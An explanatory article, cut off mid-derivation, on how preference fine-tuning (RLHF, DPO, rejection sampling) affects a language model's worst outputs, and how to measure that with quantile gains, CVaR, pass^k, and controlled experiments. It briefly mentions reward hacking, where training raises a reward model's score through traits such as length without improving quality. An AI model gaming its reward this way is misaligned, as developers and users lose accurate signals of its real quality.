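# How preference fine-tuning changes the quality of a model's weakest outputs

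## What is preference fine-tuning, and why might it remove the worst outputs?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from judgements of which of two answers is better. It follows a long first stage, in which the model learns to continue text from the web, and usually a shorter second stage, in which it learns to answer requests by imitating examples. Many developers adopted preference fine-tuning after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it remains a standard part of turning a raw model into an assistant. Developers at Meta say it works because it gets rid of the model's worst answers.

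A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce a good answer on one draw and a poor one on the next, so the model's quality on that prompt is a distribution, which a single average doesn't show.

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary widely in quality. In *Llama 2*, Meta's paper on its chat models of that name, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) drew up to 100 answers to each training prompt and scored them with an automatic judge. As they drew more answers, the best score kept rising while the median stayed the same. The model could already write answers well above its usual standard, but rarely did. The same is true of bad answers, since the worst of 100 also falls below the median, and a service with many users generates far more than 100 answers.

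### From web text to a chat model

A model gains its knowledge and fluency in pretraining, where it learns to predict each token in a vast body of text (two trillion tokens for Llama 2) from the ones before it. Its output therefore imitates both the good and the bad in that text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers may want a model to know about a misconception that half of people hold, but not to assert it half of the time. A pretrained model also does not reliably keep to the answer. In the RLHF Book (2026), Nathan Lambert gives the example of a large pretrained model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with state governors, executive orders and a note about the calendar.

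In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to give those answers high probability. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for later work, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step. Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting at 27,540 examples, after finding that a smaller set of carefully written examples improved results more than the millions available from third parties.

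SFT maximises the average log-probability of the annotators' written answers. A model does best on this measure when its answers have the same distribution as theirs. If annotators botch a certain kind of request one time in twenty, a model that fits their answers perfectly will botch it just as often.

In the next step, people compare answers instead of writing them. The developer samples several answers to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Meta's annotators saw two answers, from two variants of the model, and also marked how much better their choice was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Choosing is quick, and Meta gathered more than 1.4 million of these comparisons.

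People cannot grade every answer that a model gives during training, so the developer fits a reward model to stand in for them. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula from statistics, links scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

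Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people made as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt would not change any prediction. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

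In the last step the developer trains the chat model against the reward model. The chat model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

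The first term is the average score of the model $\pi$'s answers. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as $\pi$ moves away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new model's answers, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Touvron and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ for their smaller models and $0.005$ for their larger ones. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, training can drift towards text that the reward model scores highly but people do not like.

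If a model stops giving the worst twentieth of its answers and keeps the rest in proportion, it diverges from the original by about 0.05. If it always gives an answer it used to give once in a thousand tries, the divergence is 6.9. Removing the worst answers therefore incurs a much smaller penalty than making a rare answer universal. But doubling the share of the best twentieth produces a divergence of only about 0.02, so the penalty alone does not steer training towards removing the worst answers. Whether training removes them depends on how the scores differ from one answer to the next.

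### Training without a separate reward model, and choosing without training

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, and in that solution the score of an answer equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The shared term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. One can therefore put the chat model's own probabilities where the scores used to stand and fit the model directly to the comparisons, by minimising

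$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each update in direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the effect is strongest for pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, while RLHF keeps sampling new answers from the model as it changes.

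Best-of-n samples n answers, scores them with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model itself. Since each reply then takes n times as much computation to generate, developers also use the method to make training data. Touvron and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the best and fine-tuned the model on these much as in SFT, a procedure they call rejection sampling. They used it alone for the early RLHF versions of Llama 2's chat model and added PPO only towards the end. One side effect was that the third version, trained only on the second version's samples, was worse at rhyming verse than earlier versions. The team fixed this by bringing back the best samples from all earlier rounds.

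Preference fine-tuning is now one of several methods used after pretraining. Lambert divides them into SFT, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that pass a check, such as correct solutions to maths problems. According to Lambert, preference fine-tuning mostly shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and brings a smaller gain in capability.

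### Meta's argument about the worst answers

The claim about worst answers comes from the discussion near the end of the Llama 2 paper (2023). Touvron and colleagues observe that even proficient annotators vary a good deal in how they write, and that a model trained to imitate them learns the whole range, including the badly executed examples. An OpenAI team had similarly complained in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that training on human examples rewards a model for putting probability on all of them, including the low-quality ones.

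Touvron and colleagues suggest that people differ less when choosing between two answers than when writing their own. If that is right, a poor answer loses most of its comparisons no matter who judges, and the reward model soon learns to give such answers low scores. Training the language model to earn higher scores then makes poor answers less likely.

Touvron and colleagues qualify their claim about agreement with "arguably", and the evidence for it is indirect. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. In Meta's own evaluations, raters who compared the helpfulness of two models' answers reached between 0.37 and 0.55 on a statistic for which 1 means perfect agreement. That is moderate agreement, and neither figure has a counterpart for writing, so they don't show that people are more consistent when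 choosing between answers than when writing them. The argument can still hold, because it only requires people to agree about pairs in which one answer is plainly bad.

Thomas Scialom, who led the Llama 2 work, illustrated the idea with medical diagnoses in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Training Llama 2, 3 & 4*. If many doctors write diagnoses, most will be sound but some will be wrong, and a model that imitates them all will make mistakes too. But a doctor shown two diagnoses can easily pick the better one, and training on such choices can make the worst answers less common. Scialom had first planned to put most of the effort into written answers and collect a little preference data because everyone else was doing so. A few weeks in, human evaluators judged most of the model's answers to be better than the annotators'.

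The paper's evidence is one chart, which plots the distribution of reward-model scores for successive versions of the chat model, from the SFT models to the RLHF ones. With each version, the distribution shifts toward higher scores and its low end thins out. Touvron and colleagues write that "the worst answers are progressively removed". They report a similar thinning for safety scores.

The same passage also claims that a model's best outputs improve. A model trained by imitation can write no better than the most skilled annotators, but a model that samples freely will sometimes write something that none of them would have written, and people can recognise good writing that they could not produce. In an earlier interview, on the Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023), Scialom mostly emphasised this improvement in the best outputs. A model that imitates programmers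 writes excellent code perhaps 5 per cent of the time and middling code about half the time, and it occasionally makes a mistake. Scialom said that RLHF shifts that distribution "toward excellence", past the best annotator.

Removing a model's worst outputs requires less than making it surpass the people whose writing it learned from. To stop producing bad answers, the model needs raters who can recognize them, and it must already be able to produce better ones. It can surpass those people only if it sometimes produces an answer better than they would write and the raters notice.

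The explanation for the worst outputs also depends on where the SFT examples come from. Scialom told Latent Space that by the time of Llama 3, Meta was using almost no human-written answers at this stage and had Llama 2 generate them instead. Lambert describes a similar change in Tülu 3, an open model whose SFT stage used about a million examples, most of them synthetic. A model that imitates another model that has already been through preference fine-tuning does not inherit annotators' careless mistakes as directly. It can still give bad answers for other reasons, such as when a question goes beyond its knowledge.

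The chart is not conclusive, because its scores come from a reward model and the training was meant to raise reward-model scores. Touvron and colleagues concede elsewhere in the paper that their reward model may favour their own chat model.

The lowest scores can disappear whether training improves every answer or only the worst ones. Suppose ten answers score 1 to 10 and training adds two points to each. No answer now scores below 3, but the best answer has gained as much as the worst. Now suppose training instead raises the answers at 1 and 2 to 3 and leaves the others alone. The lowest score is again 3, but only the worst answers have improved. A shift of the whole score curve to the right looks more like the first case, though it would also fit a model whose best answers had improved the most.

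The shape may also differ between kinds of request. Touvron and colleagues drew 25 answers to each of ten factual and ten creative prompts, at a range of temperatures (the setting that controls how random the draws are). After RLHF, the answers to factual prompts were much more alike, even at high temperatures, while the answers to creative prompts kept more variety. A single curve for all prompts combines both kinds, and it can move to the right whether or not the spread of answers to any one prompt has narrowed.

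## How could one measure whether the worst outputs improve more than the best?

To find out whether the worst outputs improve more than the best, one has to decide which outputs count as the worst, then measure how much they and the best outputs improve on the same scale. A score curve that moves to the right, like Llama 2's, does not show which group gained more.

"Worst" can mean the worst of many answers to a single prompt. It can also mean the answers to prompts on which the model does worst, such as a kind of calculation it nearly always gets wrong, or failures that someone provokes by searching for wordings that make the model misbehave.

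An overall score can hide the difference between a model that fails on particular prompts and one that fails at random. Suppose Model A always fails on the same 5 per cent of prompts and only on those, while Model B fails 5 per cent of the time on every prompt. Both are 95 per cent accurate, and the worst twentieth of each model's pooled answers consists entirely of failures. After a failure, however, asking again usually produces a good answer from Model B but never from Model A. Training that only suppresses random failures would therefore fix Model B but leave Model A unchanged.

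Provoked failures come from an opponent's prompts, not from ordinary use. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 100 independent attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting one. The failure rate therefore depends on how many times the attacker tries, and means little unless the tester reports that number.

A comparison of a model before and after training must use the same prompts, because prompts also affect both the worst and best outputs, and their effect could be mistaken for a change in the model. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) grouped 1,500 instructions from a public preference dataset by quality, using criteria such as clarity and completeness. They had Llama 3 8B answer each instruction several times and scored the answers with a reward model. Better instructions raised both the lowest and highest scores in each batch of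 answers.

### Quantile gain and CVaR

Let $Q(t)$ be the score below which a share $t$ of a model's answers falls. $Q(0.05)$ marks off the worst twentieth and $Q(0.95)$ the best. The quantile gain is

$$D(t) = Q_{\text{after}}(t) - Q_{\text{before}}(t)$$

and the claim that training improves the worst outputs most becomes $D(0.05) > D(0.95)$. A gain of two points on every answer makes $D(t)$ equal to 2 everywhere, so the claim is false. The quantile gain compares two distributions. It doesn't follow individual answers, because an answer drawn before training has no counterpart afterwards.

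A quantile marks only a threshold. If the worst twentieth of answers averages 1 point before training and 3 points after, but the threshold stays at 4, then $D(0.05)$ is zero although the worst answers have improved a good deal. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, captures this change. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, who use it as a training objective, define it in two steps. For a random score $Z$ with cumulative distribution $F$, the value at risk is the lowest score at which $F$ reaches $\alpha$, and CVaR is the average score at or below that point:

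$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : F(z) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}[Z \mid Z \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)]$$

For a continuous score, the gain in CVaR is the average of $D(t)$ for $t$ from 0 to $\alpha$. One can compare it with the average gain over the best fraction $\alpha$ of answers.

Liu and colleagues prefer CVaR to the average because very safe answers can offset harmful ones in an average. Suppose 99 answers score 10 and one scores −100, for an average of 8.9. If training raises the 99 to 11 and lowers the bad one to −150, the average rises to 9.4 even though the worst 1 per cent gets much worse.

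Liu and colleagues compute CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. If a failure scores 0 and a success scores 1, the worst twentieth of Model B's answers to every prompt scores 0, so its average is 0. The worst twentieth of Model A's answers scores 1 on 95 per cent of prompts, so its average is 0.95. Pooling all the answers before taking the worst twentieth gives 0 for both models. Per-prompt CVaR therefore detects answers that are bad by chance. To find prompts that a model consistently handles badly, one has to rank the prompts by their average score.

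### Repeated attempts at tasks with checkable answers

Quantiles work badly when answers are scored only as right or wrong. If a model's failure rate falls from 10 to 6 per cent, the answer at the 5 per cent mark is wrong before and after, so $D(0.05)$ is zero. If the rate then falls from 6 to 4 per cent, that answer changes from wrong to right and $D(0.05)$ is 1.

For such tasks researchers use repeated attempts. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ are. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for a test in which a model acts as a customer-service agent, talking to a simulated customer and changing records in a shop's or airline's database. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

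$$\text{pass}^k = p^k, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, pass^k is the expected score of the worst of $k$ answers, and pass@k is the expected score of the best. Users can rarely benefit from pass@k, because they need a way to recognise the right answer. OpenAI's 2021 paper on its Codex programming models, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describes pass@k as the best of $k$ samples, chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests.

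On a single task, both measures depend only on $p$, so they add no information beyond the success rate. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) makes this point about pass@k, then shows that it doesn't hold across several tasks. One set of three tasks has success rates of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, averaging 0.53. Another has 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, averaging 0.13. Between about 20 and 2,000 attempts, the second set has the higher pass@k, because retries do little for a task that the model solves once in a thousand tries.

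These measures show how success is distributed across many tasks. Model A's pass^20 and pass@20 are both 95 per cent, while Model B's are 36 per cent and almost 100 per cent. In the shop tasks that Yao and colleagues tested, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 per cent of single attempts and had a pass^8 of about 25 per cent. If every task had had the same 61 per cent chance of success, pass^8 would have been only 2 per cent, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

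The same model can score very differently on the two measures. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@20 of 89.4 per cent but a pass^20 of 10.9 per cent. It trailed Claude Opus 5 by 15 points on single attempts (51.7 per cent against 66.5) and by 37 points on pass^20 (10.9 per cent against 47.5).

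### How the scale can create the result

Whether training improves pass^k (treated as the lower tail) more than pass@k (treated as the upper tail) depends heavily on the model's initial success rate, as the following figures for a single task show.

| Success per attempt | pass^4 (per cent) | pass@4 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 13.0 to 41.0, a gain of 28 points | 97.4 to 99.8, a gain of 2.4 points |
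| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.01 to 0.16, a gain of 0.15 points | 34.4 to 59.0, a gain of 24.7 points |

Each row shows only a rise in success per attempt, although the top row looks like strong evidence that training improved reliability and the bottom row like strong evidence that it widened the range of tasks the model can solve. If $p$ is the success rate per attempt, the slope of pass^k is $kp^{k-1}$ and that of pass@k is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. These are equal at $p = 0.5$, so a small improvement raises pass^k more than pass@k when the model already succeeds over half the time, and less when it succeeds under half the time. A researcher can avoid this misreading by showing each task's success rate before and after training.

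The same problem arises with continuous scores. Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are another way to write a probability. Raising them from −2 to −1 lifts the probability from 0.12 to 0.27, a gain of 0.15. Raising them from 2 to 3 lifts it from 0.88 to 0.95, a gain of 0.07. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two answers' reward scores is the log-odds that the first beats the second. If the worst output starts two points below a fixed rival answer and the best starts two points above it, improving each by one point is an equal gain in reward, but it raises the worst output's chance of beating the rival about twice as much.

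Both scales are valid. Stretching or squeezing a scale keeps the answers in order and preserves the sign of $D(t)$, but it can change whether $D(0.05)$ or $D(0.95)$ is larger. Some rescaling will reverse the comparison if both ends improved, but none can if the bottom rose while the top stayed the same or fell. For any other result, the researcher needs a scale that measures something meaningful in itself, such as the cost of an error or the share of users who would accept the answer, and should choose it before seeing the data.

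### Repeated samples and reworded prompts

A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt has a pass^k equal to its accuracy for every $k$. Training can therefore raise pass^k just by making the answers to each prompt more alike, without helping a user who words the request differently.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured both kinds of consistency. They started from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. For each request, they generated nine related prompts: three rephrased it, three added a formatting requirement, and three changed the condition or the task. In the extended benchmark, IFEval++, a model gets credit for a case only if it satisfies all ten prompts. They also sampled each original prompt ten times to calculate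 pass^10.

| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | pass^10, same prompt | All ten related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |

Llama-3.3-70B scored 6.5 points lower when it had to succeed ten times on the same prompt, and 21 points lower when it had to succeed on ten related prompts. The ranking of models also changed, with Gemma 3 27B placing 17th among the open models for accuracy but 7th across related prompts.

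Dong and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for pass^10 but greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, for the other two columns, so the columns are not fully comparable. Some of the related prompts also change the request instead of just rewording it. Llama-3.3-70B still scored 88.9 when it had to satisfy only the original and its three rephrasings. It scored 80.0 when the three extra formatting demands replaced the rephrasings, and 80.6 when the three changed conditions did. For this model, most of the loss came from requests that differed in substance.

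Other models are more sensitive to how a prompt presents a task. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten small models on several versions of the same tasks, varying the phrasing, the order of instructions, the framing and whether the prompt included examples. When the models judged the sentiment of sentences, the gap between the best and worst versions was 3 points for Qwen-2.5-3B and 50 for Mistral-7B. But Qwen-2.5-3B had a gap of 61 points when sorting news stories by topic, so a model's sensitivity on one task is a poor predictor of its sensitivity on another.

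### Who or what judges the answers

Llama 2's chart plots reward-model scores, which the training was meant to raise. A wrong answer that scores well is missing from the lower tail of such a chart, even though users still receive it.

In experiments on three datasets, *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that RLHF relied to a surprising extent on making answers longer. If a reward model favours length, training will remove short answers from the bottom of the score distribution whether or not they were bad. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies reward hacking (raising the score without raising the quality) and a loss of variety in the answers as the two main obstacles to getting more out of RLHF by adding data. A loss of variety can pull in both ends of the distribution.

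A partial remedy is to train on one reward model and grade with another. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compares DPO and RLHF using a separate "gold" reward as the judge, and averages over five independent training runs. But two reward models trained on similar preferences can misjudge the same outputs. Human raters who did not supply the training data are more independent, and for checkable tasks a program can verify the answer.

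An automatic scorer can mark a correct answer wrong because of its style. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models multiple-choice science questions and scored only the first character of each answer. When they told the models to reason before answering, average accuracy appeared to drop from 80 to 14 per cent, because the answers now began with words such as "Let" or "First". When they searched the same outputs for the final choice instead, accuracy was 76 per cent. Preference fine-tuning changes style, so with a scorer like this, a change in how answers begin could look like a large change in the quality of the weakest outputs.

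### Picking out the low scorers

If one picks the prompts that scored lowest before training and scores them again afterwards, their average can rise even if the model hasn't changed. For example, suppose a model is equally good on 1,000 prompts and its scores vary by chance, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If it answers each prompt once, the lowest-scoring 100 prompts will average about 1.75 points below the mean and the highest-scoring 100 about 1.75 above it. If the same model answers them all again, both groups will average close to the mean.

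The worst prompts seem to have gained 1.75 points and the best seem to have lost the same amount, even though there was no training. This is regression to the mean, and it looks just like evidence that training improves the worst outputs most. The quantile gain avoids this problem by ranking each set of answers separately. To study weak prompts specifically, one can select them using one batch of answers, then measure the change on new answers from both models.

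The method Lee and colleagues propose for improving instructions is vulnerable to this effect. It draws two answers to an instruction, and if the lower score falls below a threshold, it rewrites the instruction and draws two new answers, for up to three rounds. They set the threshold so that only about the top 30 per cent of initial scores exceeded it. If all instructions had the same distribution of scores, both answers in a new pair would have a 9 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold. About a quarter of the flagged instructions would then pass within three rounds even if the rewrites had no effect. Their main results do not have this problem because they come from testing the trained models on separate benchmarks.

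### Sampling temperature

Lowering the temperature can make a model's worst outputs rarer without any training. Sampling at temperature $T$ replaces each token's probability $p$ with $p^{1/T}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the right token at some step and a 10 per cent chance of choosing a wrong one, setting $T = 0.5$ cuts the chance of error to 1.2 per cent.

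Training that makes a model more confident has much the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), which describes a method that does this deliberately, notes that sampling the sharpened model at 0.8 resembles sampling the original at a lower temperature. The paper therefore also reports results from greedy decoding, since the most probable token is the same at every temperature. This is a useful check on accuracy, but it gives only one answer per prompt, so it can't show how the tails changed.

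Setting both models to the same temperature is thus not enough to make them comparable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which studies training on checkable answers, matches models by entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. On one set of competition maths problems, the trained model had an entropy of 0.22 at a temperature of 0.6. Matching the original model's entropy at that temperature required raising the trained model's temperature to 0.9, where its entropy was 0.47. But entropy matching can overcorrect. A model that has stopped giving bad answers will be less varied for that reason, and raising its temperature may bring some of them back.

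Testing both models over a range of temperatures is safer. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compares original models, run at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5, with models fine-tuned to produce outputs that follow a required probability distribution. None of the original models matched the fine-tuned models' combination of valid outputs and a good fit to the distribution at any of these temperatures. Temperature can only sharpen or flatten a model's existing preferences, so training had done more than that in this case.

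Testing at several temperatures also matters because the best temperature depends on the measure. One of the Codex models did best at 0.2 for pass@1 and at 0.8 for pass@100, where variety helps. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) proves that the best temperature never falls as the number of attempts grows, provided that more randomness helps harder tasks proportionally more and that performance has a single peak as temperature varies.

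The choice of sampling temperature can determine whether a trained model outperforms its base model. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning outperformed its base model at every sample count when both used a single temperature. Spreading the base model's samples over several temperatures closed the gap. Temperature can also change the trained model's score. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Qwen3-4B model trained by reinforcement learning had a pass@256 of 58.3 per cent at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4 at 0.6 and 59.1 at 0.8.

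One can't know in advance how temperature will affect a model's scores. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) finds that higher temperatures lower the maths scores of models trained purely to be more confident, but often raise those of models trained by reinforcement learning. Sometimes temperature hardly matters. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), moving between temperatures of 0 and 1 changed the rate of complete answers to 1,094 factual questions by less than half a percentage point in each of four models.

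Other sampling settings raise the same issue. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred its RLHF models' answers without top-p sampling, which discards the least probable tokens. The team therefore turned top-p off for all the versions it compared, including the models from which RLHF had started. Using the same setting for all versions could still favour the trained ones if top-p would have discarded more bad tokens from the starting models.

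### How many samples the tails need

A test that finds no failures does not rule out rare ones. If a model fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound of approximately $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So 100 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 3 per cent, and lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such trials.

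The number of prompts matters as well as the number of answers. Answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so 20 answers to each of 500 prompts are not 10,000 independent trials. Even if none of the answers fails, the rule's upper bound of 0.03 per cent on the failure rate is not justified. For any one of those prompts, 20 answers without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 14 per cent.

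Quantiles have a similar problem. With 20 answers to a prompt, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of them comes from the worst twentieth of the model's possible answers. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) estimates how a model's performance varies over many versions of a prompt. About 200 evaluations were enough to estimate the median accurately, but the extreme quantiles usually needed more.

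For pass^k, Yao and colleagues give an estimate that is correct on average. If $c$ of $n$ attempts succeed, it is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The estimate of pass^k becomes very noisy when $k$ is close to $n$. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 attempts, which yields a pass^8 estimate of 2.2 per cent, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80 per cent and attempts are independent, that chance is 16.8 per cent. Ten attempts by such an agent would yield an estimate of 0 about a third of the time and 100 per cent about a tenth of the time. Averaging over hundreds of tasks reduces this noise, but the estimate for a single task is unreliable. Real attempts may also influence one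 another, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^k then no longer equals the single-attempt success rate raised to the power $k$.

### A sound experiment

A fair test would start with one SFT model and train two versions of it. One would go through preference fine-tuning. The other, as a control, would get more SFT on the preferred answers from the same comparisons, using the same amount of computation. Without this control, one can't tell whether the lower tail improved because the model learned from comparisons or because it saw more good answers. For RLHF, the total computation should include generating and scoring answers during training.

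Dong and colleagues ran a small comparison of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a fresh set of related prompts. SFT raised the model's score across all ten IFEval++ prompts to more than 45 per cent, and DPO did worse. They drew no general conclusion, partly because of how they built the pairs. When every sampled answer to a prompt met its conditions, they labelled the longest as rejected, so some pairs trained the model to avoid an acceptable answer. They also used the same learning rate for both methods, which may not suit both equally well. A fair comparison would tune each method separately and repeat the training several times, since two runs of the same method can differ.

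All three models, including the untouched original, would then answer the same prompts, none of which were used in training. With 500 prompts and 200 answers to each, the worst 5% for each prompt would contain ten answers. Each model would run at several temperatures, and some prompts would be worded in several ways. Empty or cut-off answers would have to count as failures, because dropping them would remove part of the lower tail.

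The judges should be people or programs that played no part in the training, and they should not know which model wrote which answer. If human ratings of 300,000 answers cost too much, a separate model can score them all while people rate a random sample from each part of the score range. The experimenters should also record the length of each answer, to see whether a gain remains among answers of similar length.

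The analysis would compute $D(t)$ and CVaR for each prompt and average them over prompts. Since answers to the same prompt are related, the error bars should come from resampling whole prompts. For tasks with checkable answers, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses two tests that compare results on the same task before and after a change. McNemar's test compares the number of tasks that became consistently solved with the number that stopped being consistently solved. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also detects smaller changes, such as a task that goes from one success to two.

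The quantity of most interest is how much more the bottom gained than the top, compared with the same difference under SFT:

$$\big[D_{\text{pref}}(0.05) - D_{\text{pref}}(0.95)\big] - \big[D_{\text{SFT}}(0.05) - D_{\text{SFT}}(0.95)\big]$$

A positive value would mean that learning from comparisons skews improvement toward the worst outputs more than imitation does. If lowering the original model's temperature produces the same pattern, developers could get that benefit without preference fine-tuning.

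## Which outputs should improve most if the reward is right?

If a reward model's scores equalled the true quality of every answer, we could calculate the quantile gain $D(t)$ without an experiment. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, so the distribution of quality before training and $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty, determine the distribution after it. Real reward models make mistakes, but assuming a perfect one lets us see what the training method does by itself.

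For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Rafailov and colleagues solve it in an appendix to their DPO paper. Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, one can move the reward inside the logarithm, and the bracket becomes

$$-\beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The products in the denominator do not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, gives a proper probability distribution:

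$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective now equals $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$. Training cannot change $Z$, which depends only on the reference model and the rewards. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

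Ideally, RLHF therefore reweights the model's answers by multiplying each one's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If one answer scores $\beta$ points more than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7. Two answers with the same score keep their relative odds. DPO aims at the same optimum.

### Every quantile rises or stays level

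An answer's weight is $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. The weights average 1 over the reference model's answers, and better answers have larger weights. The answers below any quality threshold therefore have an average weight of at most 1, so their share of the output cannot grow. Because this is true for every threshold, no quantile of quality falls.

Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves it for RLHF with a correct reward, where quality is the probability that an answer is acceptable. The result holds for each prompt and for the pooled answers to all prompts, because the pooled share below a threshold is the average of the shares for each prompt. The trained model is therefore at least as good on average for anyone who never prefers a worse answer to a better one, however much they care about each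 step in quality.

Dominance holds whenever the scores rank the answers correctly, even if their exact values are wrong, because better answers still get larger weights. But dominance only means that $D(t)$ is never negative. A model would satisfy it if its best answers gained three points and its worst gained nothing, or the reverse.

To compare the gains, one needs to know how much probability crosses each quantile and how densely the answers lie there. When $\beta$ is large, so that training changes the model only slightly, the gain is approximately

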